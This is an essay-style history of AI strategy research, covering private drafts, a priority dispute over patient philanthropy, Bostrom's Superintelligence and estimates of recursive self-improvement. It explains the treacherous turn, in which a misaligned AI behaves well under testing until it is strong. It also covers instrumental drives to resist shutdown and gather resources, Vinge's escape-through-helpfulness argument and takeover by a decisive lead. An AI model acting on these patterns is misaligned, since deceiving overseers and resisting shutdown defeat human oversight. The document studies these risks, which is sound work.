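The field grew, but much of the discussion stayed private. In 2019 Dai asked on LessWrong, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* The AI safety drafts Dai had received for comment often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for such research. Some commenters almost never wrote in public. Many arguments in the comments never became public, because the author disagreed with them or had no room for them in the final version.

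Several of the answers concerned reputation. The user ESRogs thought people did not want to go on record with an off-the-cuff remark, especially if they represented an organisation. Raemon, from the team that runs LessWrong, added that some people had hazardous or semi-secret information, but thought that comfort was often more important than secrecy. In public, a loosely worded remark may attract critics who miss its point, and the author must then argue about a side issue or appear to be dodging. Lukas Gloor said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to write it. Convenience also mattered, since Google Docs lets people comment on a particular line.

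Another user, Thrasymachus, defended the practice, arguing that authors can choose their best critics and make embarrassing mistakes in private, and that readers get a better final version. Thrasymachus added that authors may invite outsiders who comment well in public to read future drafts. One participant, apparently Dai, replied that this caused anxiety, because a single poor comment might end the invitations. The same person had gained access to a couple of important drafts, still unpublished, only by hearing about them by accident and asking to see them.

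The arguments for private drafts are mostly about improving a text before publication, and they do not justify leaving it unpublished for years. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Max Daniel (2020) thought that some material stayed in private documents only because people worried too much about hazardous information or about looking unpolished, but that in other cases they had good reasons.

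Tomasik (2012), in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, had already pointed out that strangers cannot find a private discussion through a search engine. Their comments may be the most useful, because the participants are least likely to have heard their ideas. Tomasik opens with a remark by Yudkowsky, who said he usually declined one-on-one correspondence because it took as much time as talking to thousands of people. Yet according to Muehlhauser, many of Yudkowsky's strategic arguments had reached only the few people in the room when he made them.

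There seems to be no published measure of how much strategic work remained private in 2025 or 2026. *The problem with Google Docs*, by a developer of what became Google Docs, suggests a reason why good information about AI is hard to find even when nobody means to hide it. The software lets people edit a document together but does not organise the conversation around it, so the reasoning gets separated from the text.

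### The patient donor, found again

A 2020 dispute offers a rare chance to compare private knowledge with the public record. It was about charity rather than AI, but involved some of the same people. The economist Philip Trammell had argued that donors who care equally about present and future people should often invest their money and give it away later.

The argument depends on pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. In a standard economic model that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, the interest rate is

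r = δ + ηg,

where δ is people's pure time preference, g is the rate at which their consumption grows, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. A donor who invests for t years multiplies the money by e^(rt). Meanwhile the recipients get richer, which divides the good that each dollar does by e^(ηgt). The net effect is to multiply the good done by e^(δt), so a donor with no time preference gains by waiting whenever the recipients are impatient.

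Suppose δ is 1%, g is 2% and η is 1, so that the interest rate is 3%. After 50 years, $100 grows to about $448. Each dollar then does 37% as much good as it would have at the start, so the gift does as much good as $165 would have done then. If δ were zero, the interest rate would be 2% and waiting would gain nothing.

In the thread Daniel started, Michael Dickens wrote that Trammell's argument was new as far as he knew. Shulman replied that people had discussed it since before the effective altruism movement began, and named Hanson as a particularly devoted advocate. Dickens then found a 2013 post by Hanson and agreed, but Trammell did not. Hanson had written that positive interest rates were all a donor needed, whereas Trammell's condition was that the rate should include the recipients' impatience. These conditions can give different answers, as the example with δ at zero shows. Trammell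 asked who had made the point earlier so that he could cite them. Everyone in this exchange posted under their own name, and Trammell, posting as "trammell", called the disputed argument "my own point".

Cotton-Barratt, whose essays on diminishing returns came up earlier, did not know where the idea came from. But he remembered the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano making the point about pure time preference at a weekend event in about 2014, during a debate on whether to give now or later.

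Shulman recalled discussions from 2008 to 2012 about the *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change that set pure time preference at only 0.1% a year. Critics objected that the same reasoning would require people to save enormous amounts, 97.5% by one calculation. Shulman said he and others had used this in private to argue that a patient donor should save unless they had an exceptional opportunity to do good immediately. As evidence, he pointed to a 2012 blog post, probably *Philosophers vs economists on discounting*.

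Trammell read the post as making a different claim, that policymakers who did not discount the future would invest more. They might also redistribute more to the poor, so a donor with a fixed budget would still have to decide whether to make up for too little investment or too little redistribution. Shulman answered that people had explicitly discussed the donor's case at the time. He said he had cited the post only to show that they had such considerations in mind, and that nobody had published a full account. Trammell asked him and Cotton-Barratt to post any other unpublished insights from before 2015, so that newcomers would not have to rediscover them.

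### How far to trust the recollections

Shulman and Cotton-Barratt both remembered the idea, but from different occasions. Cotton-Barratt credited somebody else, so vanity probably doesn't explain his memory. He was unsure of the year, however, and he wrote after Shulman had called the idea old, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Even so, the argument takes only a few lines to derive from the standard model, which people discussing the *Stern Review* had in mind, so they probably had the idea or something close to it.

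It is less certain that they had exactly Trammell's version. The only document anyone produced from those discussions contains a related but different claim. That fits Shulman's explanation, but it also fits the possibility that Trammell's work made the missing step so obvious that people later wrongly remembered having taken it. Dated emails could settle the matter, and Shulman mentioned private correspondence, but nobody posted any in the thread.

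The episode is one example of the overlap we would expect if newcomers mostly find what insiders already know, but it doesn't show how common such overlap is. Insiders have much more reason to speak up when they recognise an idea than when it is new to them. A fairer test would be for insiders to write a dated list of their unpublished arguments, in a sentence or two each, before reading what outsiders produce. They could keep the list private until later to address some of the worries about half-baked or hazardous ideas.

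The private discussions were of little use to the public. The occasions that Shulman and Cotton-Barratt remembered were six to twelve years before the 2020 thread. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* later counted patient philanthropy among the insights that were new and useful for deciding what to do. Shulman welcomed Trammell's work, partly because there had been no full account before.

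### Whether outsiders should wait

Dai argued in 2013 that if Yudkowsky and Shulman could not or would not write down their ideas, others had to do the work themselves, even if that meant retracing many of the same steps. Otherwise, only two or three people would have thought deeply about strategy by the time very capable AI arrived. Dai saw Muehlhauser's failed attempts as one more reason for newcomers to catch up only with what was public, because they showed that nobody could expect the insiders to publish much soon.

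Muehlhauser answered that the work was coming out, though more slowly than anyone would like, and that outsiders could already do cutting-edge work without repeating what insiders had done. For example, the 2013 reports by Yudkowsky and Grace described data that somebody could collect, and Grace had further notes for anyone who asked. In its review, MIRI also planned to publish short descriptions of strategic projects for graduate students.

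This reply works better for collecting data than for finding new arguments, because someone who gathers figures on progress in computing can be fairly sure that no insider already has them, while someone with an argument that seems new can't be sure that no insider has already thought of it. Another commenter in the 2013 thread raised a related problem with Dai's plan. If insiders had little reason to comment on outsiders' posts, readers would not know which arguments were new and which had a simple answer that the author had missed.

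In Trammell's case, insiders did respond. Within three days of Dickens calling the argument new, Shulman and Cotton-Barratt had both said publicly what they remembered. Their comments were brief and did not settle who had the argument first, but they recorded some private history that nobody had published. Publishing a rediscovery may therefore be an easy way to find out what insiders know, if they read it and care enough to reply.

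## Bostrom's Superintelligence: new ideas or a written record

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the largest attempt to write down the insiders' arguments. It considers how machines might become far more intelligent than people, why this could end in human extinction, and what might prevent it. Before it came out, Muehlhauser doubted that the many person-years of work on it had produced any insight new to insiders.

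### How Bostrom wrote the book

Bostrom started in 2009 on a book about existential risks in general, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, that chapter soon grew beyond what Bostrom had planned, because the subject was deeper and wider than he had expected. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile, adds that Bostrom had sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but many of those problems came to seem less compelling as the AI chapter grew. Eventually he pasted the AI chapter into a new file. In January 2011 FHI passed an early manuscript around at a conference where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. The book came out in summer 2014. A comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, apparently by Muehlhauser, attributes most of the delay to the publisher.

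"Many person-years" is therefore plausible, though Bostrom was also running an institute. A study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, and its members meanwhile wrote their own papers. MIRI's staff spent about 100 hours on comments, roughly a twentieth of a person-year, so Bostrom and his colleagues probably did most of the work.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom does not present the central ideas as his own. He writes that Good "might have been the first" to describe the essentials of an intelligence explosion. He takes from Hanson the estimate that another jump in growth like the Industrial Revolution would make the world economy double about every two weeks. He also warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong, though he doesn't know which ones. Khatchadourian says the book was not meant as "a treatise of deep originality", and that Bostrom's contribution was to apply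 the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought. The publisher's description calls the book "profoundly ambitious and original", but this is weak evidence because publishers tend to praise their books this way.

This fits Muehlhauser's account so far, but his test was whether the book contained anything new to insiders, and by September 2013 drafts had been circulating for more than two and a half years. His 2012 timeline uses two of the book's terms, "treacherous turn" and "perverse instantiation" (a machine fulfilling a wish in a way nobody wanted), and cites the unpublished book for both. If Bostrom had thought of something new in 2010, insiders would already have known about it by the time Muehlhauser looked. It would be fairer to compare the book with what people knew in 2009, which we can partly learn from older documents.

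### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have making paperclips as its only goal, and greater intelligence need not give it a better one.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from FHI, compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's claim in 1739 that reason and morality are independent. Several people had already applied a similar idea to machines. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines the right aims. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that people must keep the computer's goals attuned to their own, though he was not convinced that this would be difficult. A comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*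 quotes a 1974 article by Versenyi, who argued that robots would be perfectly safe only if their makers knew exactly what humans want, now and in all future contingencies. All three assumed that intelligence alone would not give a machine good goals.

Yudkowsky argued the point at length in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, so insiders had known the idea for at least ten years when *Superintelligence* appeared. It had not always been obvious to Yudkowsky, who believed in the late 1990s that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it.

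Bostrom's 2012 paper added a name for the thesis and an argument for it that does not depend on any one theory of motivation. It also limited the thesis to the claim that such combinations are possible, which leaves open how easily anyone could give a machine a particular goal. The book chapter mostly repeats the paper.

### Most goals make power and self-preservation useful

Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or cure diseases, it will get more done if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more computers and money. Survival helps with nearly any goal, so the machine has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct.

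The first public, general argument for this seems to be AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. Earlier writers had described the behaviour without deriving it. The program in Ryan's 1977 novel protects itself and gathers resources. Good's 1970 machine gets round its off switch, but he did not explain why a machine with an unrelated goal would do so.

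Bostrom credits Omohundro's work and widens the argument. He argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He also discusses exceptions, such as an agent that might let its goals change if others would trust it more as a result. He avoids the word "drives", which suggests urges like hunger. These are useful corrections, but the main insight was Omohundro's. Omohundro knew the early researchers and spoke at their events, but he was not one of the few people Muehlhauser credited.

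### A misaligned AI would behave well until it is strong

A machine whose goals its makers would reject does best by cooperating while they can still shut it down or alter it. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. Good behaviour under test is therefore poor evidence of good goals, at least in a machine intelligent enough to understand its position.

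Besides Ryan's program, which fakes its own death, there is a 1993 argument by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. His argument contains the main mechanism, helpfulness as a means of escape, but he used it to show that confinement would fail and drew no conclusion about testing. In 2010 Shulman started from Omohundro's drives and asked when an AI that had them would do better to attack humans than to cooperate.

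Bostrom uses this to argue against the plan of keeping an AI in a closed environment, watching it, and releasing it if it behaves. In his story, early, clumsy systems cause accidents and better ones cause fewer. The evidence for safety keeps improving until the turn, so people conclude from long experience that smarter machines are safer, and those who keep issuing warnings lose credibility.

Of the four arguments, this one is the best candidate for a strategic insight that took shape during the writing. It would overturn a plan that many sensible people would otherwise follow. The name was in use by 2012, when Muehlhauser cited the draft as its source. It is uncertain whether Bostrom had the idea first, because he may have got it from a colleague or from one of the unrecorded conversations at MIRI.

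### One project could gain a decisive lead

If AI improves slowly, rivals can keep up by copying, hiring and spying. If it goes from human level to far beyond in a few days, a project that is six months ahead will finish that jump before the next one starts it. The leading project could then be powerful enough to impose its will on everybody else.

This argument has the most predecessors. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control. In the same year, fourteen years before the passage that Bostrom quotes, Good suggested that a machine would probably pass from inferior to superior when it could do its own programming. Cade's forecast of a single world authority appeared in 1966, as did D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, which told a similar story about American and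 Soviet computers.

Hanson made the main objection in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that many projects would trade and copy improvements, so none would get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

The book made the disagreement more precise by comparing how long the rapid rise lasts with how far ahead in time the leader is of the runner-up. History gives some idea of the size of such leads. The first Soviet atomic bomb came 49 months after the American one, and the first American satellite came four months after Sputnik. With gaps like these, a rise lasting days would probably leave one winner, a rise lasting decades probably would not, and anything in between could go either way. Cade had predicted a single power outright, whereas Bostrom gave conditions for one. Judging whether those conditions will be met depends mostly on a growth model of self-improvement.

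### Whether a small group found them

Traces of all four arguments appear outside the circle of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shulman. Most are decades older than the circle's work, and most are only hints. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, describes most thinking about it before 2000 as extremely speculative, and quotes Turing's admission that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. The circle's main contribution was to turn such hints into arguments with stated premises, although Omohundro did this first for one of the four. The claim that a small group picked up these ideas is fairly accurate if "picked up" means collected and sharpened, but not if it means discovered.

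It is also hard to say who belonged to the group. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, and his blog began as a group blog linked to the institute. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg all belonged to the extropians mailing list, which Bostrom joined in 1996. Subscribers agreed to keep the list's early discussions private, so outsiders can't check who said what in its first years. Some ideas that seem to be Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's may have come from a list member whom few people now remember.

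The four arguments were easy in the sense that none needed evidence that was unavailable in Good's time, and each can be explained in a few sentences. Yet about sixty years passed between Turing's warning and the 2012 paper, most likely because hardly anyone was working on the subject. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. The delay shows that simple, important arguments can go unnoticed for decades in a neglected field, but it isn't evidence about whether any were left in 2013.

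### Readers, money and critics

*Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* best-seller. Bill Gates recommended it, and Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that his first objective had been achieved, since many people now took the problem seriously, including some funders and technical people.

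Money followed in early 2015, when Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research, of which FHI's researchers received $1.8 million. By Sandberg's figures, FHI had raised about £4.4 million from its main early sources up to 2016. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it a single grant of £13.3 million, about three times as much, but FHI left a large part of it unspent because the university limited hiring. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff.

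It is hard to say how much of this was due to the book, because AI itself was improving fast. AI researchers who met at Asilomar in California in 2009 were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In January 2015, after a meeting in Puerto Rico that Bostrom attended, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Between the two meetings, neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising speech and images. Khatchadourian suggests that the book drew a strong response partly because of these advances. The case for its influence is strongest with Musk, who praised it publicly a few months before he gave the money.

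The book's effect on careers is harder to trace, and it may not all have been good. Dai worried in 2013 that work on the dangers of AI would draw people into building it, and a best-seller can draw in more people than a mathematics workshop. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, though they might well have started an AI company without reading Bostrom.

The book also gave critics a fixed text to answer, though many did not use it. The AI researchers whom Khatchadourian quotes mostly said that the danger was too remote to discuss, and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft called the whole debate a matter of religion. Others responded to what Bostrom had written. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) objects that a better definition of intelligence would have helped to resolve the arguments, and that the intelligence of individual humans is hard to separate from that of the groups in which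 it evolved. Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, published a long report in 2019 arguing that Bostrom expected the wrong kind of AI. A reading group on LessWrong covered a section of the book each week, with posts such as *Superintelligence 5* that summarized the section and suggested further research.

Readers can also quote a printed prediction and test it, which they can't do with an unrecorded remark at a strategy meeting. Bostrom wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would very probably have matched the rest of human intelligence already, or be a very short step away. *Book Review* (2026) counts this among the predictions that were "perhaps a little wide of the mark". That judgment depends on how many years a very short step may take, and models have improved a good deal since fluent ones first appeared.

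### Writing up as a way of finding out

MIRI had classed much of the book as exposition, but writing it changed Bostrom's own priorities. He had published on superintelligence since the 1990s, but misjudged how much there was to say about it until he tried to fit it into a chapter. He then set the other risks aside, and FHI turned to AI with him. The institute was winding down its work on human enhancement, so it would have turned to something else anyway. But the discovery that AI deserved a whole book was a reason to change plans, and Bostrom made it while trying to explain what he already knew.

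Writing an argument down also exposes missing steps that a sympathetic listener would supply in conversation without noticing. In April 2012 a philosophy blogger noted that Bostrom's paper explicitly defended two theses but also relied on an unstated third. The two theses imply that a machine with strange goals would probably seek resources. The conclusion that the machine is dangerous also requires the premise that its ways of getting them would harm people.

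Stating an old worry as a mathematical model can produce a new insight. FHI's researchers noticed early on that competing AI projects might neglect safety in order to win. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed this worry as a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*, first issued in 2013, and were surprised to find that the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's progress. A team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners, so openness between competitors does not always help.

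If writing and discovery overlap like this, the years spent on *Superintelligence* went into both, and nobody can say how much went into each. That is another reason not to treat those years as the time needed to find an insight.

Careful exposition does not always produce new ideas. Muehlhauser found nothing new to him when he wrote his timeline of early ideas. But he was putting other people's statements in order, and did not have to make one argument hold together from beginning to end. In the exchange with Dai, he explained that the exposition MIRI had cut in 2013 was the very basic kind, which more than 20 people could write. That kind of work takes little effort because it skips the hard steps, where a writer is most likely to find a mistake.

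## How fast self-improving AI would speed up

According to Bostrom, whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals depends on how long AI would take to go from human-level to vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky and Grace worked on this question in two 2013 reports. Muehlhauser thought these reports set up the problem but produced no new insight, and that the problem needed a larger study. Other researchers have since done a good part of that study.

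### What Yudkowsky asked

Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that this depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

He illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of the split atoms' fragments.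 If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three ways self-improving AI could behave. In an "intelligence fizzle", the easy improvements run out almost at once. Suppose an AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gains log(w) units in return. If w is 100, the AI gains 4.61 units. Reinvesting them raises the gain to 4.65, and the next round adds less than 0.001.

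In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains for decades and grown roughly exponentially. Growth gradually speeds up as AI systems take over more of the work, but no single system contributes more than a tiny share. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself by rewriting its software or getting hold of more existing computers. It doesn't have to wait for new chip factories, so the improvements follow one another quickly.

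Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, based largely on evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that each gain in intelligence needed exponentially more effort than the last. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He proposed that researchers turn each side's view into explicit growth curves, combine them in a common model, and discard those that conflict with history. He thought this would take at least as much work as a PhD thesis and yield crude answers to only a few questions.

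The report also explains why Muehlhauser saw no new insight in it. Yudkowsky wrote that a formal argument for an explosion would not change his policies, because he already expected one. Only a surprising result would change them, and he thought early models were more likely to produce the answer "Dunno". When he announced the report on LessWrong, he gave an example of an idea he considered new. He argued that the growth of our ancestors' brains shows that extra brain tissue became more useful over time, presumably because its wiring had improved. People tend to treat that growth as evidence of how much intelligence a bigger brain gives. His idea may have been new, but it supported what he already believed and gave MIRI no reason to change its plans.

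The philosopher David Chalmers had identified the key quantity before Yudkowsky did. Chalmers wrote that everything depended on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky added a survey of the evidence and a plan for testing it. Even insiders needed the plan. He mentions that his and Shulman's median estimates of when AI would arrive differed by 45 years, and that they were still trying to find out why.

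### What Grace measured

Grace (2013) collected data on how fast algorithms had improved in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. A better algorithm gets the same result with less computing, or a better result with the same computing. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, had doubled in speed every year. Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true had improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking steeply.

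Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year. These figures may be too high for algorithms in general, since some of the data came from people who had chosen fast-improving programs to make a point.

Smooth progress was mildly reassuring, but it didn't answer Yudkowsky's question. Grace wanted to know how much improvement one year of an intelligent person's time produces, but mostly had data on the improvement alone. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is hard to find out how many hours they spent and how many of the ideas came from others. Human programmers also did all of this work, so it may not show how fast progress would be once AI improves itself. Yudkowsky noted that a pile of uranium looks calm as you add bricks to it, until the reaction begins to sustain itself.

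Grace also noticed the problem with units of progress that Guzey and colleagues later raised about computer chips, and suggested measuring progress in the same units as the research that goes into it. Later models do this with the assumption that doubling software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers it can run.

The last piece of evidence in Grace's 2013 report was an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun describing a "smashing victory" in an image-recognition contest in October 2012. A neural network had an error rate of 15%, while everyone else's was 25%. The report included this as an anecdote at the end of a chapter, but much of the later evidence comes from the kind of AI that the result made popular. AI Impacts, a project that republished Grace's findings, warned that they left out everything since 2013, including much faster progress in machine learning.

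Thompson and Sherry (2022) built on Grace's report in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, which cited it as one of a few earlier studies and extended the search to 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

### Why a small difference in returns matters

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

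If all past research counts as one unit and the AI workforce starts out doing one unit a year, the total doubles from one unit to two in 12 months. If r is 1.5, efficiency has by then doubled one and a half times, to about 2.8 times its original level, so the workforce does about 2.8 units a year. The next doubling, from two units to four, takes two more units of work, or about 8.5 months. Efficiency is then eight times its original level, and the four units needed for the third doubling take six months.

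If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold in the first year. The next two units take 17 months, and the four after that take 24 months.

| Doubling of total research | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

When r is one, the workforce doubles each time the work needed for the next step doubles, so growth is exponential. The growth rate rises if r is above one and falls if r is below one, though the software improves even then. To keep the arithmetic simple, the workforce here grows only at the end of each step.

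If r stayed at 1.5, the steps would shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so at some point r must fall or something else must run short. Knowing r isn't enough to tell how far AI would get before then.

### Estimates of the returns

To estimate r for the past, researchers divide the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times total research effort doubled. For example, four doublings of efficiency from three doublings of effort would give an r of 1.33. If one of the four efficiency doublings had another cause, r would fall to 1. Modest measurement errors can therefore change whether the model predicts an explosion.

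Efficiency is the easier half to measure. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, had fallen 44-fold. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted a statistical model to image recognition results and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. They also found that algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress, which is close to the top of Grace's range for older algorithms.

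Some of this progress may come from data rather than cleverer methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times, though results may differ for full-size models. If gains depend on collecting more and better text, a larger AI workforce may not be able to produce them by thinking alone.

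Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff was based on the computing power needed to train AI systems that could do a growing share of human work, including AI research. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, considered the narrower case shown in the table above, a "software-only" explosion in which AI research is automated but the stock of chips does not grow. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2013, when he compared an AI that could improve itself without new chip factories to a nuclear reactor that can sustain its chain reaction with only the neutrons released immediately by fission.

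Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run, but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If companies find the design while their runs are small and then buy more chips, anyone who later compares the two designs will credit the researchers with a fourfold gain. With a fixed stock of chips, most of that gain would never have appeared. Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time. Davidson is guessing how often companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

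Researchers also need to know how much AI already speeds up research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cites two estimates based on researchers' own reports, about 4× from Anthropic and about 2× from METR, both given with strong warnings. Anthropic also says that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a post summarised in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a speed-up of more than 2× for each researcher, which could still be much less than 8×.

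The gains so far may also be the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, its first day's harvest is a poor guide to how much it will pick later.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) brings together many of these estimates. In its models, better AI speeds up research, which improves AI further, through several feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of the effects along it. For example, if a 10% rise in AI ability speeds up research by 5%, and each 10% rise in research speed adds 10% to the growth of ability, the loop has a strength of 0.5. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by themselves,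 but that they are getting stronger.

Two of the economists were more cautious in a note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), where they called the paper's numbers very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain link is how much improvements in AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to what Yudkowsky had asked 13 years earlier. The two economists could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

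### Whether computing power would hold research back

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. But researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments.

Suppose that output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that ten times as many researchers sharing the same computers get only about three times as much done. With r at 1.5, the three steps in the table then take 12, 14 and 17 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6. The forecast changes from explosive growth to slowing growth, although the returns to research are the same. Under this assumption, r would have to exceed two for growth to accelerate. If thinking could not replace experiments at all, extra researchers sharing the same computers would get no more done.

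The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models to the data and got divergent results. The evidence is also limited because it covers only four companies over eleven years.

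Much of the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so if small experiments are enough, AI researchers can run more and more of them on the same chips. If the important results show up only in models as large as the best current ones, more efficient software helps much less. Davidson's example of a design that helps mainly in large runs is a reason to worry that small experiments won't be enough.

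Whitfill has explained that the analysis starts from an AI that can fully replace human researchers. It therefore does not cover the period in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest. Trammell, the economist behind the argument about patient donors, co-wrote the 2026 paper on self-improvement. He also wrote a report for Epoch AI, listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), on another limit, which is that some research has to happen in sequence. Adding workers may not speed up that research much, even after AI has taken over all of it.

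### OpenAI's training losses

The evidence improved in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave figures that AI companies had rarely shared. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing them "took some consideration" because they show competitors where the company stands. The figures cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

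In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI had tested all of them on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

A break like this might mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there are other possible causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, people did most of the research at an ordinary pace, and the results arrived together, along with larger training runs that the company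 could have done sooner. If a backlog caused the break, the loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out, whereas self-improvement strong enough to sustain itself should make the loss fall faster and faster.

There had been similar breaks before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies began training models to reason through problems step by step at about that time. Later, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Many people attribute the 2025 break to AI help with programming, but each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have adopted the new kind of training later.

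Loss is also only a partial measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download, ability at the same loss still rose about half as fast as it did among the best of these models overall.

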